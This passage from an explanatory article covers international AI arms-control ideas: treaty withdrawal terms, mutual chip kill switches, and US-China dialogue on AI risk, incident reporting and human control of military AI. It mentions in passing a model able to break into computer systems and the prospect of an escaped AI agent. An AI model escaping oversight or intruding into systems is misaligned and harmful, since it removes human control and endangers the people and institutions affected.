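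Under the draft agreement, a member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a government determined to leave could refuse to hand anything over.

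Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that they leave out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, require licences that both must keep renewing, or put important data centres in third countries. These measures would hurt a violator without a bombing raid or a Council vote, so they look more credible than military threats. But each country would give a rival the power to disable part of its economy, which could also happen through a mistake or a stolen key.

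### Where do the United States and China stand?

The United States and China are a long way from any of this. They held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in California in 2023. When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. The two sides nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

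Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into a wide range of computer systems, alarmed the U.S. and Chinese governments in spring 2026 and revived interest in talks. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), and neither had to limit anything.

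Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is broader and vaguer. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks and keep AI under human control.

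The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major military action. Even with good definitions, the promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector could count every chip in a command centre without learning whether an officer had considered the machine's advice or simply approved it.

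Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first session of the dialogue in September. The governments scheduled the second for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give China and other countries a greater say. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

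Verification is on neither list. The closest item is the Chinese account's suggestion of consequences for failing to report an incident. In an opinion article for 财新网, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to the promises that companies now make voluntarily, but the governments would still need a way to check each other's developers.

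Few observers expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he wants "reasonable" rules, but he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include an international inspectorate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China objected, and may now be even more inclined to see a chip registry as a way to enforce American export controls. The leaders' next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

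The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. US reporting rules still fall short of this, since even California's law may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

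A working channel between two governments would let one explain that an escaped AI agent was an accident before the other treated it as an attack. It could also give them some practice at verification. When one reported an incident, the other could compare the report with its own intelligence, without sending inspectors.
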